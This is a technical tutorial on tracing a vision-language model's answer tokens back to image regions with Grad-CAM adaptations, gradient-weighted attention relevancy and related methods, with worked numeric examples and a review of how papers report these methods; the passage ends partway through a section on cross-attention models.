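# Tracing a vision-language model's answer tokens back to the image with Grad-CAM, gradient-weighted attention and layer-wise relevance propagation

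## What does it mean to attribute an answer token to an image?

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. Given a street photograph and the question "What colour is the bus?", it might write "Red." Attribution methods give each part of the image a number for its contribution to that word, and the numbers are usually shown as a heat map on top of the photograph. A user can use the map to check whether the answer is based on the bus, on a red shop front behind it, or on hardly anything in the picture. The last case is possible because a language model can often guess the colour of a bus from the question alone.

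Three families of methods compute these numbers by working backward through the network from the chosen word: adaptations of Grad-CAM, gradient-weighted attention, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). All of them need the model's weights and internal values, so researchers test them on open models. They often use LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), which has a conveniently simple design and was introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023).

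### From pixels to the word "red"

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the successor model, LLaVA-1.5. It resizes the photograph to 336 × 336 pixels, and its vision encoder divides the result into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. The encoder is a vision transformer (ViT) from CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) used the ViT design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* to show that a transformer can work directly on a sequence of image patches.

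The encoder returns one vector per patch. Information can pass between any two patches inside the encoder, so the vector at the bus's headlight may also carry information about the street. A projector, here a small two-layer network, converts each vector to the size the language model requires, producing the visual tokens. As *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) notes, the 24 × 24 grid exists before the projector. The projector processes the vectors separately and preserves their order, so visual token 300 still belongs to patch 300. This correspondence makes it possible to draw the 576 scores as a picture.

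The language model in LLaVA-1.5 is Vicuna, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. It is a decoder, which predicts each token from the tokens before it. The question's word pieces become vectors of the same size as the visual tokens, and the model joins both into one sequence. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the image part as prefix tokens, and papers often number the visual tokens from 1, but text can come before the image. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an attribution method, uses a prompt template that puts a marker for the start of the user's turn before the image. Code that takes the first 576 positions as the image would then include some text and shift the whole heat map by a few cells.

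At the last position the decoder turns its final vector into one logit for every item in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities, the assistant picks "Red", appends it to the sequence and runs again for the next token. In the first LLaVA paper Liu and colleagues write the probability of a whole answer as a product:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L \mid \text{image, question}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid \text{image, question}, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

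Each factor is a separate prediction and needs its own attribution. Which factor matters depends on the answer's wording. In an example from the LLaVA-1.5 paper, a partly trained model answered a question about a shirt with "The man is wearing a yellow shirt." When the prompt also asked for a single word or phrase, it answered "Yellow." The colour is the sixth word of the first answer and the only word of the second.

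Other assistants lay out the grid differently, which changes how much of the image one heat-map cell covers. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes InternVL3.5, which takes 448 × 448 pixels and merges each 2 × 2 block of visual tokens into one, leaving 256 tokens that each cover 28 × 28 pixels. LLaVA-NeXT encodes several tiles and a reduced copy of the whole image, for a total of 2,880 visual tokens at 672 × 672 pixels. The same part of the bus is therefore encoded more than once, and the scores have to be combined in the heat map. *Moving Beyond Diversity* (2026) gives that total and also describes a Qwen-VL model, built on the Qwen2.5 language model, whose number of visual tokens varies with the image.

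### Inside the decoder

Every decoder layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, a design that goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) and their paper *Attention Is All You Need*. In the attention block each position multiplies its current vector by learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The queries, keys and values of all positions form the matrices Q, K and V, and one attention head computes

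$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores moderate. M is the causal mask. It adds 0 where position i may read from position j, and minus infinity where j comes later than i, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. The softmax outputs the attention map, whose rows each sum to 1. Row t describes "which previous tokens token t reads from" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

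Suppose an attention head at the last position gives scores of 2, 1 and 0 to a bus patch, a sky patch and the word "colour". The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weight of 0.67 only determines how much of the bus patch's value vector the head copies. If that vector has no effect on the logit for "red", or lowers it, the large weight is no evidence that the patch supported the answer. This is why gradient-weighted methods combine the attention map with a gradient.

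The blocks do not replace the vector at a position. They add to it. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, write the update for position i in layer l as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

with $a$ the output of attention and $f$ the output of the feed-forward block. This running sum is the residual stream, and the path that carries the old vector forward unchanged is a residual or skip connection. A good deal of information takes that path. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025), in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, a review of explanation research from 2020 to early 2024, remark that few studies have examined it thoroughly.

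Normalization layers keep the stream's values in a workable range. LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, while RMSNorm, which Vicuna uses, divides by the root mean square. The 2017 transformer normalized after each addition, whereas Vicuna normalizes the input to each block and normalizes again before computing the logits. Because the divisor depends on every entry, changing one entry also rescales all the others, which makes each entry's contribution hard to isolate.

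Finally, we need the gradient of a logit with respect to a number inside the network, which is the rate at which the logit would change if that number changed slightly. A single backward pass computes these rates for the whole network, starting from the logit and multiplying local slopes layer by layer.

### One logit, and the position where it arises

An attribution is a list of scores $R_1,\dots,R_N$, one for each image part, computed for a single logit $z$. A positive score means the part raised $z$, and a negative score means it lowered $z$, though some methods discard the negative scores.

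An image patch can raise a token's logit without making that token more likely relative to another. Suppose the logit for "red" is 18 and the logit for "blue" is 15, so the softmax makes "red" about twenty times as probable as "blue". A patch that adds 2 to both logits gets a clearly positive score for "red" but leaves that ratio unchanged. To explain why the model wrote "red" rather than "blue", we need to attribute the difference between the two logits.

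Choosing the right position causes more trouble in practice. Suppose the prompt has 24 text tokens, including markers, and 576 visual tokens, so the input fills positions 1 to 600. The model computes the logit for "Red" at position 600, which holds the last token of the prompt. "Red" then enters the sequence at position 601, where the model computes the logit for the full stop. Vaswani and colleagues built this one-position offset into the original decoder. According to Bousselham and colleagues, the reason to read at the current last position is that, under the causal mask, its hidden state is the "sole information bottleneck" through which the image and all earlier tokens reach the prediction. In the longer answer about the shirt, the map for "yellow" therefore comes from the row for "a", the word before it.

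Reading row 601 to explain "Red" is an off-by-one error, and its effect depends on how the map is computed. Raw attention gives a plausible heat map for the wrong prediction, the full stop. A gradient-based method that starts from the correct logit gives image scores of zero, because a logit computed at position 600 cannot depend on anything later, so row 601 receives no gradient. If the code also takes the "Red" logit from position 601, the map explains the model's score for writing "Red" a second time. This last mistake is the worst, since nothing looks broken. Published formulas do not always specify which row to use. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025), another attribution method for vision-language models, labels the rows by the generated token t and states no shift, so anyone who implements it has to work out the index first.

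### Input×gradient, and why it is noisy

The simplest backward method multiplies each input value by its gradient. For visual token k, with entries $v_{kj}$, the score is

$$R_k=\sum_j v_{kj}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial v_{kj}}$$

A visual token's score estimates how far the logit would fall if the token's vector shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant as it shrinks. For example, a token with vector (2, 1) and gradient (0.5, −0.2) has a score of 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, while a token with vector (1, −1) and gradient (1.0, 0.5) has a score of 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

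The assumption holds in a purely linear model but can fail badly in others. Suppose the logit is the smaller of $x_1+x_2$ and 1, and both inputs equal 1. The sum is 2, so a small change in either input leaves the logit at 1, and both gradients are zero. Input×gradient therefore gives both inputs a score of zero, although removing both would reduce the logit from 1 to 0.

Depth causes a different problem. Every layer is slightly nonlinear because of the softmax, the normalization or the feed-forward block, and stacking many such layers produces a function whose slope can change sharply over a short distance. Shen describes gradients that fluctuate strongly and yield speckled heat maps, and calls this gradient shattering, a term from 2017 work by David Balduzzi and colleagues. Shen mentions the problem in passing and does not measure it, but it is reasonable to expect it here, since a gradient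 passes through dozens of layers in two networks on its way from the word "Red" to the pixels. Much of the later work on attribution averages, filters or replaces this gradient.

### Where a method can stop

A backward method can stop at the decoder's attention maps, where the row for the predicting position already contains a weight for each visual token. It can also stop at the visual token vectors, either as they enter the decoder or at some layer inside it, and add up the scores of each vector's entries. Or it can continue through the projector and the vision encoder to the pixels, which gives a much finer map but passes the calculation through many more layers.

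Adaptations of Grad-CAM weight the vectors at the visual token positions of a chosen layer by the gradient of the answer token's logit, and they usually trace the answer no further back than those vectors. The version of gradient-weighted attention that Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf published in 2021 multiplies every attention map by its gradient, keeps the positive part and accumulates the result over the layers. It stops at the attention maps. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the logit backward and divides it among the inputs of each layer by fixed rules. It can stop at the visual tokens, but its rules also apply to a vision encoder, so it is the most direct of the three methods for attributing an answer to pixels.

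A map that stops in the decoder scores visual tokens, and drawing it on the photograph assumes that each token represents its own patch. That may not be true, because the encoder mixes information between patches. Neo and colleagues tested the assumption on LLaVA-1.5 with 4,318 simple photographs, each containing one small target object. They replaced chosen visual tokens with an average token and counted how often the model stopped identifying the object correctly. Replacing only the tokens on the object, 12.6 on average, had this effect on 33% of the image descriptions that had named it. Replacing the directly neighbouring tokens as well, 33.4 in all, raised the figure to 72%. The figure was only 5% for tokens with unusually large norms, which might have stored information about the whole image.

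So the information is near the object but extends past its edge, and a heat map from the decoder is best read with a margin of about one cell. However, the photographs were favourable, and the results could differ for a crowded scene. The same experiment also ranked tokens with integrated gradients, which averages gradients over many steps between a baseline and the real input. Replacing the top-ranked tokens did less damage than replacing a similar number of tokens on and around the object. This may be partly because the researchers computed the ranking for the answer "Yes" to a question about the object and then applied it to other prompts too.

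### How to test a heat map

Nobody has a correct heat map to compare with, so researchers rely on indirect tests. The deletion test removes parts of the image from highest to lowest score and tracks the model's confidence in its original answer. If the map is good, confidence in "Red" falls early. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the parts in the same order, so a good map makes confidence recover early. Researchers usually summarize each test by the area under the confidence curve (AUC).

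Whether a high score is good depends on how a paper measures confidence. Shen uses the log-likelihood of the answer, rescaled between the blurred and the intact image, so a low deletion score and a high insertion score are good. Bousselham and colleagues use perplexity, which rises as confidence falls, so in their tables a high deletion score and a low insertion score are good. For example, if the probability of a one-token answer drops from 0.8 to 0.2, perplexity rises from 1.25 to 5, a ratio of 4. They also report a "positive" perturbation test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first and should give a high value, and a "negative" one, which removes the lowest-scoring pixels first and should give a low value. The ranges differ so much between models that scores can only be compared within one model.

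In both tests, some of the lost confidence may occur because grey or blurred holes make the image unlike the photographs in the training data. The result is distorted in the other direction when the model can confidently guess "Red" from the question alone, because its confidence then stays high whatever the test removes.

Overlap tests compare the heat map with an outline of the object. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that the map and the outline share by the total area they cover together. IoU needs a threshold to turn the map into a shape, and Bousselham and colleagues choose the best of 20 thresholds for each image, which raises every method's score. Their soft-IoU uses the raw scores instead. The energy pointing game measures the percentage of the total score that falls inside the outline. If the bus fills a quarter of the photograph, a uniform map scores 25%, so a score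 of 27% would be almost no evidence that the map picks out the bus.

Some studies replace the outline with records of where people looked. Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) standardizes the heat map to a mean of zero and averages it over the places that drew the most human attention, so a score of zero is roughly chance level. A rank correlation instead compares the whole heat map with the whole map of human attention. Agreement with people or with an outline shows that a heat map is plausible, but a faithful map can lack this agreement. In an example from Shen, a model correctly identified a clay tennis court. People had looked at the player, while the heat map highlighted the orange surface and the court lines, which are better evidence for the answer. Kibria and colleagues found evaluation in this field "largely non-systematic", and with so many measures in use, two papers can rank different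 methods first without either being wrong.

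## How is Grad-CAM adapted to a model without convolutional feature maps?

Grad-CAM stands for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues published it in 2017 for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters over an image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responds at each location. Grad-CAM gives every channel a weight and adds the channels up. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, write it as

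$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{uv}},\qquad L_{uv}=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv}\Big)$$

Here $y$ is the score of the class to explain, and $A^k_{uv}$ is the activation of channel k at row u and column v of an H × W grid. The weight $\alpha_k$ is the gradient of $y$ with respect to $A^k_{uv}$, averaged over all locations. The heat map $L$ keeps only the positive sums, and software then enlarges it to the size of the image.

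Suppose a CNN recognizes a red bus, and its last layer has two channels and four locations:

| | Bus front | Bus side | Shop | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, activation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 1, gradient | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Channel 2, activation | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Channel 2, gradient | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The weights are 0.25 for channel 1 and −0.2 for channel 2. The bus front scores 0.25 × 4 = 1.0, and the bus side scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.3. The shop scores −0.6, which the cut-off raises to 0, and the sky scores 0.

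Averaging the gradients is harmless if the CNN ends by averaging each channel over the grid and feeding the averages to a linear classifier, because the gradient is then the same at every location. In other CNNs it is a reasonable approximation, because each channel comes from a single filter and so means roughly the same thing wherever it is active.

A transformer has a list of token vectors instead of convolutional feature maps. We can still arrange the visual tokens in a grid and treat the entries of each vector as channels, but nothing in the architecture ties one entry to one visual pattern. Attention also mixes information between the tokens in every layer. A decoder adds another difficulty, because the image can affect the answer token's logit only through attention. Researchers use the name Grad-CAM for several methods that handle these problems differently.

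### Using an attention map as the feature map

One adaptation treats the attention heads as channels. Let $A^h_{ti}$ be the weight with which head h at the predicting position t reads from visual token i, and let $N$ be the number of visual tokens. Applied to the logit $z$, the formula that Wall and colleagues give for attention maps becomes

$$\alpha_h=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{\partial z}{\partial A^h_{ti}},\qquad L_i=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_h \alpha_h A^h_{ti}\Big)$$

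Many papers skip the averaging and multiply each attention weight by its own gradient. With $H$ now the number of heads, the score is

$$L_i=\frac{1}{H}\sum_h \max\Big(0,\frac{\partial z}{\partial A^h_{ti}}\Big)A^h_{ti}$$

This version identifies the visual tokens that raised the logit when the predicting position attended to them in the chosen layer. The gradient can reverse the ranking from attention alone. If a head attends to a bus patch with weight 0.67 and to a sky patch with weight 0.24, but the gradients are 0.3 and 1.5, the bus patch scores 0.20 and the sky patch 0.36 before division by $H$.

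In another of their 2021 papers, Chefer, Gur and Wolf needed Grad-CAM as a baseline for a ViT classifier, so they applied it to an attention map. Such a classifier often predicts the class from [CLS], an extra token that represents no patch. They therefore used the [CLS] row of the last attention layer, which they called "the best way we found". ALBEF, a vision-language model from the same year, has separate cross-attention layers in which text tokens attend to image tokens. Its Grad-CAM maps come from the third layer of the multimodal encoder, with scores averaged over heads and text tokens. LLaVA has no cross-attention, but the text rows and visual columns of its self-attention maps serve the same purpose.

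Bousselham and colleagues list attention times gradient as a separate baseline, Attn×Grad, and sum it over all layers. The name Grad-CAM fits the unaveraged version only loosely, since that version has no channel weights and is closer to gradient-weighted attention relevancy.

### Using the visual tokens inside the decoder

Another adaptation stays nearer to the original formula. It takes the vectors $h_i$ at the visual positions of a chosen decoder layer and treats each entry k as a channel:

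$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{\partial z}{\partial h_{ik}},\qquad L_i=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_k h_{ik}\Big)$$

The Grad-CAM baseline of Bousselham and colleagues uses the same vectors but does not average the gradient:

$$E_i=\sum_k\max\Big(0,\;h_{ik}\frac{\partial z}{\partial h_{ik}}\Big)$$

This version of Grad-CAM is input×gradient at a hidden layer, with the negative products removed. Bousselham and colleagues then add up the maps of all the answer tokens, so words such as "the" also contribute. Their formula doesn't specify the layer, which makes their Grad-CAM results hard to reproduce.

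Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a similar method for LLaVA in *SurgXBench*, a benchmark of vision-language models on surgical images. They take the gradient of a token's logit with respect to the visual features in the decoder's "last layer" and then follow the standard Grad-CAM steps. They do not say whether they mean the layer's input or its output, but only the input can yield a map, because the layer's outputs at the image positions do not affect a later token's logit.

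### Why the last block's output gives a blank map

The decoder computes the logit from the final vector at the predicting position t. With $w$ as the output weights for the explained token and $L$ now the number of blocks,

$$z_t=w\cdot\text{Norm}(h_t^{L})$$

The final vectors at the visual positions do not appear in this formula. They could affect $z_t$ only if position t read from them later, and no attention follows the last block. Therefore

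$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial h_i^{L}}=0\quad\text{for every visual position } i$$

The gradient is exactly zero for any photograph. The feed-forward block processes each position separately, so the gradient is also zero with respect to every vector at a visual position after the last attention step.

The input to the last block is different. From each input vector the block computes a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, which position t can read. For one head, the gradient is

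$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial h_i^{L-1}}=\Big(\frac{\partial k_i}{\partial h_i^{L-1}}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial k_i}+\Big(\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial h_i^{L-1}}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial v_i}$$

and the contributions of all heads add up. This is usually nonzero. Wall and colleagues number six places in a transformer block where Grad-CAM could take its features, F1 to F6. In the last decoder block, only two of them can produce a map of the image:

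| Place in the last decoder block | Gradient of the answer token's logit |
|---|---|
| F1, normalized input to attention | Usually nonzero at visual positions |
| F2, attention map | Usually nonzero in the predicting position's row, zero in all others |
| F3, output of each head | Zero at visual positions |
| F4, normalized input to the feed-forward block | Zero at visual positions |
| F5, output of the feed-forward block | Zero at visual positions |
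| F6, output of the whole block | Zero at visual positions |

Classifiers that read only [CLS] have the same problem, which is why Chefer and colleagues turned to the attention map. Wall and colleagues also encountered it when they tested Grad-CAM at the different places in a standard ViT, using a photograph of a terrier. Some of the last-layer maps were nearly blank.

Wall and colleagues describe a variant that produces a map even where the gradient is zero. It takes the channel weights from the gradient at [CLS] and applies them to the patch vectors. After the last attention step, the patches can no longer affect the class score, yet this map can still highlight the object. It measures how well each patch's vector matches the direction that would raise the score at [CLS]. That may be useful for finding the object, but the map is misleading because it does not measure what each patch contributed.

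### Choosing an earlier layer

Using the input to the last block avoids the blank map but misses most of the path from the image to the answer. Suppose the bus adds 2.5 to the logit for "Red". Of this, 2.0 comes through the word "colour", which attends to the bus patches in block 10 and to which the predicting position later attends. The other 0.5 comes from the predicting position attending directly to the bus patches in block 25. A map computed at the input to block 20 can reflect only the 0.5, because the information behind the other 2.0 is already in the text tokens.

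A map computed where the visual tokens enter the decoder covers both routes, but its gradient has to pass through every block and is likely to be noisier. No layer avoids both problems, so comparing several is worthwhile.

The position of the evidence can also shift with depth. Under the causal mask, a visual token can attend to patches in the rows above it and to those on its left in the same row, but not to later ones. A high score for a visual token in a deep layer may therefore partly reflect evidence from higher up in the image.

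Cheng and colleagues found that LLaVA's heat maps overlapped less with the relevant regions than the heat maps of the general image-text matching models in their benchmark did. They call the LLaVA analysis a "soft interpretability measure". That caution is justified because, if the map came from the input to the last block, it would miss any image information that the text positions had picked up in earlier blocks.

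### Stopping in the vision encoder

Grad-CAM can also use the patch vectors at the last normalization layer of the vision encoder. With $n_i$ for the normalized vector of patch i, and $y$ for a class score or an answer token's logit, the formula is

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{\partial y}{\partial n_{ik}},\qquad L_i=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_k n_{ik}\Big)$$

This map estimates which patch vectors near the end of the encoder raised the score. In an assistant, the gradient flows back through the whole decoder and the projector, so it accounts for every path from those vectors to the answer.

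*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) uses this version for two ViT classifiers. It takes the tokens from the second normalization layer of the last encoder block, reshapes them into a grid and enlarges it. The paper describes using a normalization layer in the last block as common practice. But the second normalization layer is place F4, after the last attention step, so every patch gradient there is zero if the classifier reads only [CLS]. A classifier that averages the patch vectors avoids this problem, but the description of the method does not say which kind the paper used. CLIP-ES, a segmentation method, uses the normalization layer before attention in the last block, where patches can still affect [CLS].

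Assistants such as LLaVA pass the patch vectors to the projector, so Grad-CAM can work at a layer where it fails for a [CLS] classifier. The answer must still depend on that layer's output. Some models pass on vectors from an earlier encoder block, so their last block has no effect on the answer.

SurgXBench uses the name Grad-CAM for two different attribution methods, which can cause confusion. Cheng and colleagues used the original Grad-CAM for surgical models with convolutional encoders, such as SurgVLP. For transformers they used gradient-weighted attention relevancy, but they labeled the result "Grad-CAM-ViT" in one formula. On their measure of overlap with instruments and moving tissue, the general model BLIP scored 47.5% and SurgVLP 22.1%. They concluded that surgical models focus less on the relevant regions, but part of the gap may come from using different attribution methods for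 the two groups of models.

They also blacked out the highest-scoring 20% of the image for SurgVLP. Its top five predictions then no longer included the correct instrument, action and target in 28.2% of the frames where they had before. We would need the same test with randomly chosen areas to know whether that is a large effect.

### Averaging, cutting and reshaping

Even with a fixed layer, the order of operations changes the map. The numbers from the bus example can stand for two entries of four visual tokens:

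| Procedure | Bus front | Bus side | Shop | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the gradients, sum, cut at zero | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply by each token's own gradient, sum, cut at zero | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Multiply by each token's own gradient, cut at zero, sum | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Averaging removes the shop because channel 2 has a negative gradient on average, although its gradient at the shop is positive. In a CNN, averaging can be sensible smoothing. In a decoder, different heads may read from different visual tokens, and the same entry can help the answer at one token and hurt it at another, so the averaged weight may be wrong for both.

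Setting negative values to zero before the sum is even riskier than doing it afterward. If a token has 4,000 entries, half contributing +0.001 and half −0.001, its total effect is zero, but removing the negative half first gives a total of 2. Bousselham and colleagues' baseline uses this order, so a visual token with many small, opposing contributions can look important. In either order, removing negative values also hides evidence against the answer. A blue car that lowered the logit for "Red" would look the same as an empty patch of road.

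To reshape the scores into a grid, we have to remove [CLS] and any other token that does not represent a patch, then fill the grid in the order the encoder read the patches. Papers usually rescale the map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This removes the overall size of the scores, so a word that barely depended on the image can get a map as bright as the one for "Red".

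According to Wall and colleagues, the formula in a paper on classifying lung nodules averages the gradient over each token's entries to get one weight per token, then sums the weighted vectors over all tokens. Taken literally, this gives one number per vector entry rather than one per patch, so the result can't be mapped onto the image.

### What the audit of 175 papers found

For their August 2026 audit, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar in April for papers since 2021 that mentioned both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept the about 550 papers available from the conference archives of the Computer Vision Foundation and NeurIPS or from the journal *IEEE Access*. After checking these by hand and adding earlier work that some of them relied on, they had 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a transformer, including 54 about vision-language models.

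They sorted the papers by what each cited for its method:

| Basis for using Grad-CAM on a transformer | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only the original Grad-CAM or other methods designed for CNNs | 101 (58%) |
| A justification, or an explicit reference to earlier work on transformers | 26 (15%) |
| A relevant transformer paper, with no clear statement that they used its method | 18 (10%) |
| Only a software library, pytorch-grad-cam | 17 (10%) |
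| Nothing | 13 (7%) |

These figures cover only citations, and a paper that cites only the original method may still name its layer in the text. Wall and colleagues conclude that most of the papers don't fully describe their procedure, but they give no total for those that omit the layer, the target or the handling of tokens.

They discuss such gaps for the 13 distinct methods they examined closely. The exact source of the features was unclear in five of them, as was the way of combining heads or tokens. Two were vague about which score they explained. Three are listed as unclear about [CLS], although the supplement notes that one of these, the lung nodule paper, states that it removes the token. These 13 were among the better documented papers, so the gaps are probably more common in the rest.

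The missing details matter because Grad-CAM can produce many different maps for the same image. A standard ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, so six places per layer and two ways of taking the gradient weights give 144 maps for one image and one class. In the terrier example, some maps picked out the dog, while others highlighted the background or looked almost inverted. An author could choose the most convincing map without meaning to mislead anyone. Of the 175 papers, 135 used Grad-CAM only as an illustration, where the harm is limited, but 17 used it for quantitative analysis and 23 built it into a larger method.

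The audit did not test whether any of the maps were faithful to the model. Wall and colleagues ask authors to report the feature source, the explained score, how extra tokens are treated, how scores are combined, the reshaping, and whether the gradient comes from before or after the softmax. The gradient of a probability also depends on the competing tokens, so it can give a different map from the gradient of the logit. The audit's taxonomy covers image encoders and cross-attention, so anyone explaining a LLaVA-style decoder also has to report the answer token and the position of its logit.

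For the bus, a paper could report all of this in a few lines: "We explain the logit for 'Red' at position 600 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. We take the 576 visual token vectors at the input to decoder block 16, before normalization, and multiply each entry by its own gradient. We sum the products for each token, then set negative sums to zero. We place the scores row by row on a 24 × 24 grid, enlarge it to 336 × 336 pixels with bilinear interpolation, and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1."

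## How does gradient-weighted attention relevancy work?

A Grad-CAM map comes from one layer, so it can miss image information that reached the answer by another route. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, proposed combining the attention maps of all layers. Their method, relevancy propagation, tracks which tokens each position has received information from, directly or through other tokens. It can then mark the bus as relevant even if information about its colour reached the answer through the word "colour". Later papers also call the method TMME, CheferCAM or Grad×AttnRoll.

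### Why the gradient comes before the head average

Attention rollout, an older method published by Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema in 2020, also combines all layers. It averages the attention heads in each layer, adds the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the resulting matrices together. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), Chefer, Gur and Wolf objected that rollout gives the same map for every class because its calculation doesn't depend on the class. Rollout also mixes attention that helped the prediction with attention that hurt it.

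A plain average has the further problem that heads differ in importance, as Elena Voita and colleagues showed in 2019. Suppose two heads at the predicting position read from a bus patch and a sky patch, and we want to explain the logit for "Red":

| | Bus | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1, attention | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Head 1, gradient | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Head 2, attention | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Head 2, gradient | −0.1 | −0.5 |
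| Plain average of the attention | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Average of the positive products | 0.30 | 0.01 |

The plain average ranks the sky first because head 2 attends to it strongly, although that attention lowers the logit. Relevancy propagation multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero and only then averages over the $H$ heads:

$$\bar A=\frac{1}{H}\sum_h \max\Big(0,\;\frac{\partial z}{\partial A^h}\odot A^h\Big)$$

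The symbol ⊙ means that matching entries are multiplied. The calculation is the same as in the unaveraged attention version of Grad-CAM, but it is done for every row of every layer's attention map.

The three researchers had already used gradients this way in their 2020 method, but they multiplied them by LRP scores for the attention weights:

$$\bar A=\frac{1}{H}\sum_h \max\Big(0,\;\frac{\partial z}{\partial A^h}\odot R^{A,h}\Big)$$

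Here $R^{A,h}$ is the relevance that LRP assigns to each attention weight of head $h$. Computing it requires special backward rules for every layer of the network. The 2021 method replaces this relevance with the attention weight, so an implementation only has to record the attention maps and their gradients.

*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) argues that most methods treat attention heads too uniformly. Its method for image classifiers, GradSkip, gives each head an explicit weight with two parts. One part is larger if the head attends to tokens with large gradients, and the other is larger if its attention is concentrated on few tokens. Using both parts worked better in the paper's tests than using either alone. The criticism applies more to rollout than to relevancy propagation, in which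 a head with small gradients already adds little to the average. Concentration is also weak evidence of influence, since a head can focus on a patch that has no effect on the answer.

### Adding up the layers

The method stores its results in a matrix $R$. Row p contains the relevance of every token to position p. Before the first layer, each token holds only its own information, so $R$ starts as the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. Then, from the first layer to the last, each self-attention layer updates it:

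$$R\leftarrow R+\bar A R$$

The product $\bar A R$ adds the information each position receives through attention in this layer, including what the tokens it attends to had accumulated in earlier layers. Keeping the old $R$ is a simple way to account for the residual connection.

Take two image tokens, v1 and v2, and an answer position a. Suppose the gradient-weighted attention $\bar A$ has these values, with zero everywhere else:

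| | Reads v1 | Reads v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, position v2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Layer 1, position a | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Layer 2, position a | 0.1 | 0.4 |

After layer 1, with the tokens in the order v1, v2, a, the matrix is

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.3&1&0\\0.2&0.1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In layer 2, position a reads v2 with weight 0.4, and 0.3 of v1 is already in v2. The answer row therefore ends at

$$\text{v1: } 0.2+0.1+0.4\times0.3=0.42,\qquad \text{v2: } 0.1+0.4=0.50$$

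The last layer alone gives v1 a relevancy of 0.1 and v2 0.4, so v2 looks four times as important. Over both layers, their relevancies are nearly equal because v1 also contributed in layer 1 and through v2.

With $L$ layers, the updates multiply out to

$$R=(I+\bar A_L)\cdots(I+\bar A_2)(I+\bar A_1)$$

This is a sum over every route from one token to another, including routes that skip any number of layers. The number of routes grows very quickly with depth, which becomes a problem in large decoders.

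The final scores are not shares of the logit. In the example, the gradient for "v2 reads v1" in layer 1 already reflects what happens to that information later, including a's reading of v2. The update then multiplies by the layer 2 weight as well, so a's reading of v2 counts twice. The ranking therefore depends on the scale of the explained score. Doubling the logit would double every gradient and each direct contribution, but it would quadruple the contribution through v2, from 0.12 to 0.48. The scores would become 1.08 for v1 and 1.00 for v2, reversing their order even though only the scale changed.

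Taking gradients of the token's probability instead of its logit can change the ranking in the same way. When the model gives one token nearly all the probability, these gradients are tiny, so the indirect routes nearly disappear from the map.

### Models that keep text and image apart

The single update rule is enough for LLaVA because its decoder has one sequence and therefore one joint matrix. Other models keep text and image in separate streams that exchange information through cross-attention, where one stream supplies the queries and the other supplies the keys and values. If both streams attend to each other this way, the model uses co-attention.

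These models need a matrix for each combination of streams. $R^{xy}$ holds the relevance of stream y's tokens to stream x's tokens, where x and y are text and image in either order. The matrices $R^{xx}$ and $R^{yy}$ start as identity matrices. $R^{xy}$ and $R^{yx}$ start at zero because neither stream has information from the other yet.

A self-attention layer in stream x updates two matrices:

$$R^{xx}\leftarrow R^{xx}+\bar A R^{xx},\qquad R^{xy}\leftarrow R^{xy}+\bar A R^{xy}$$

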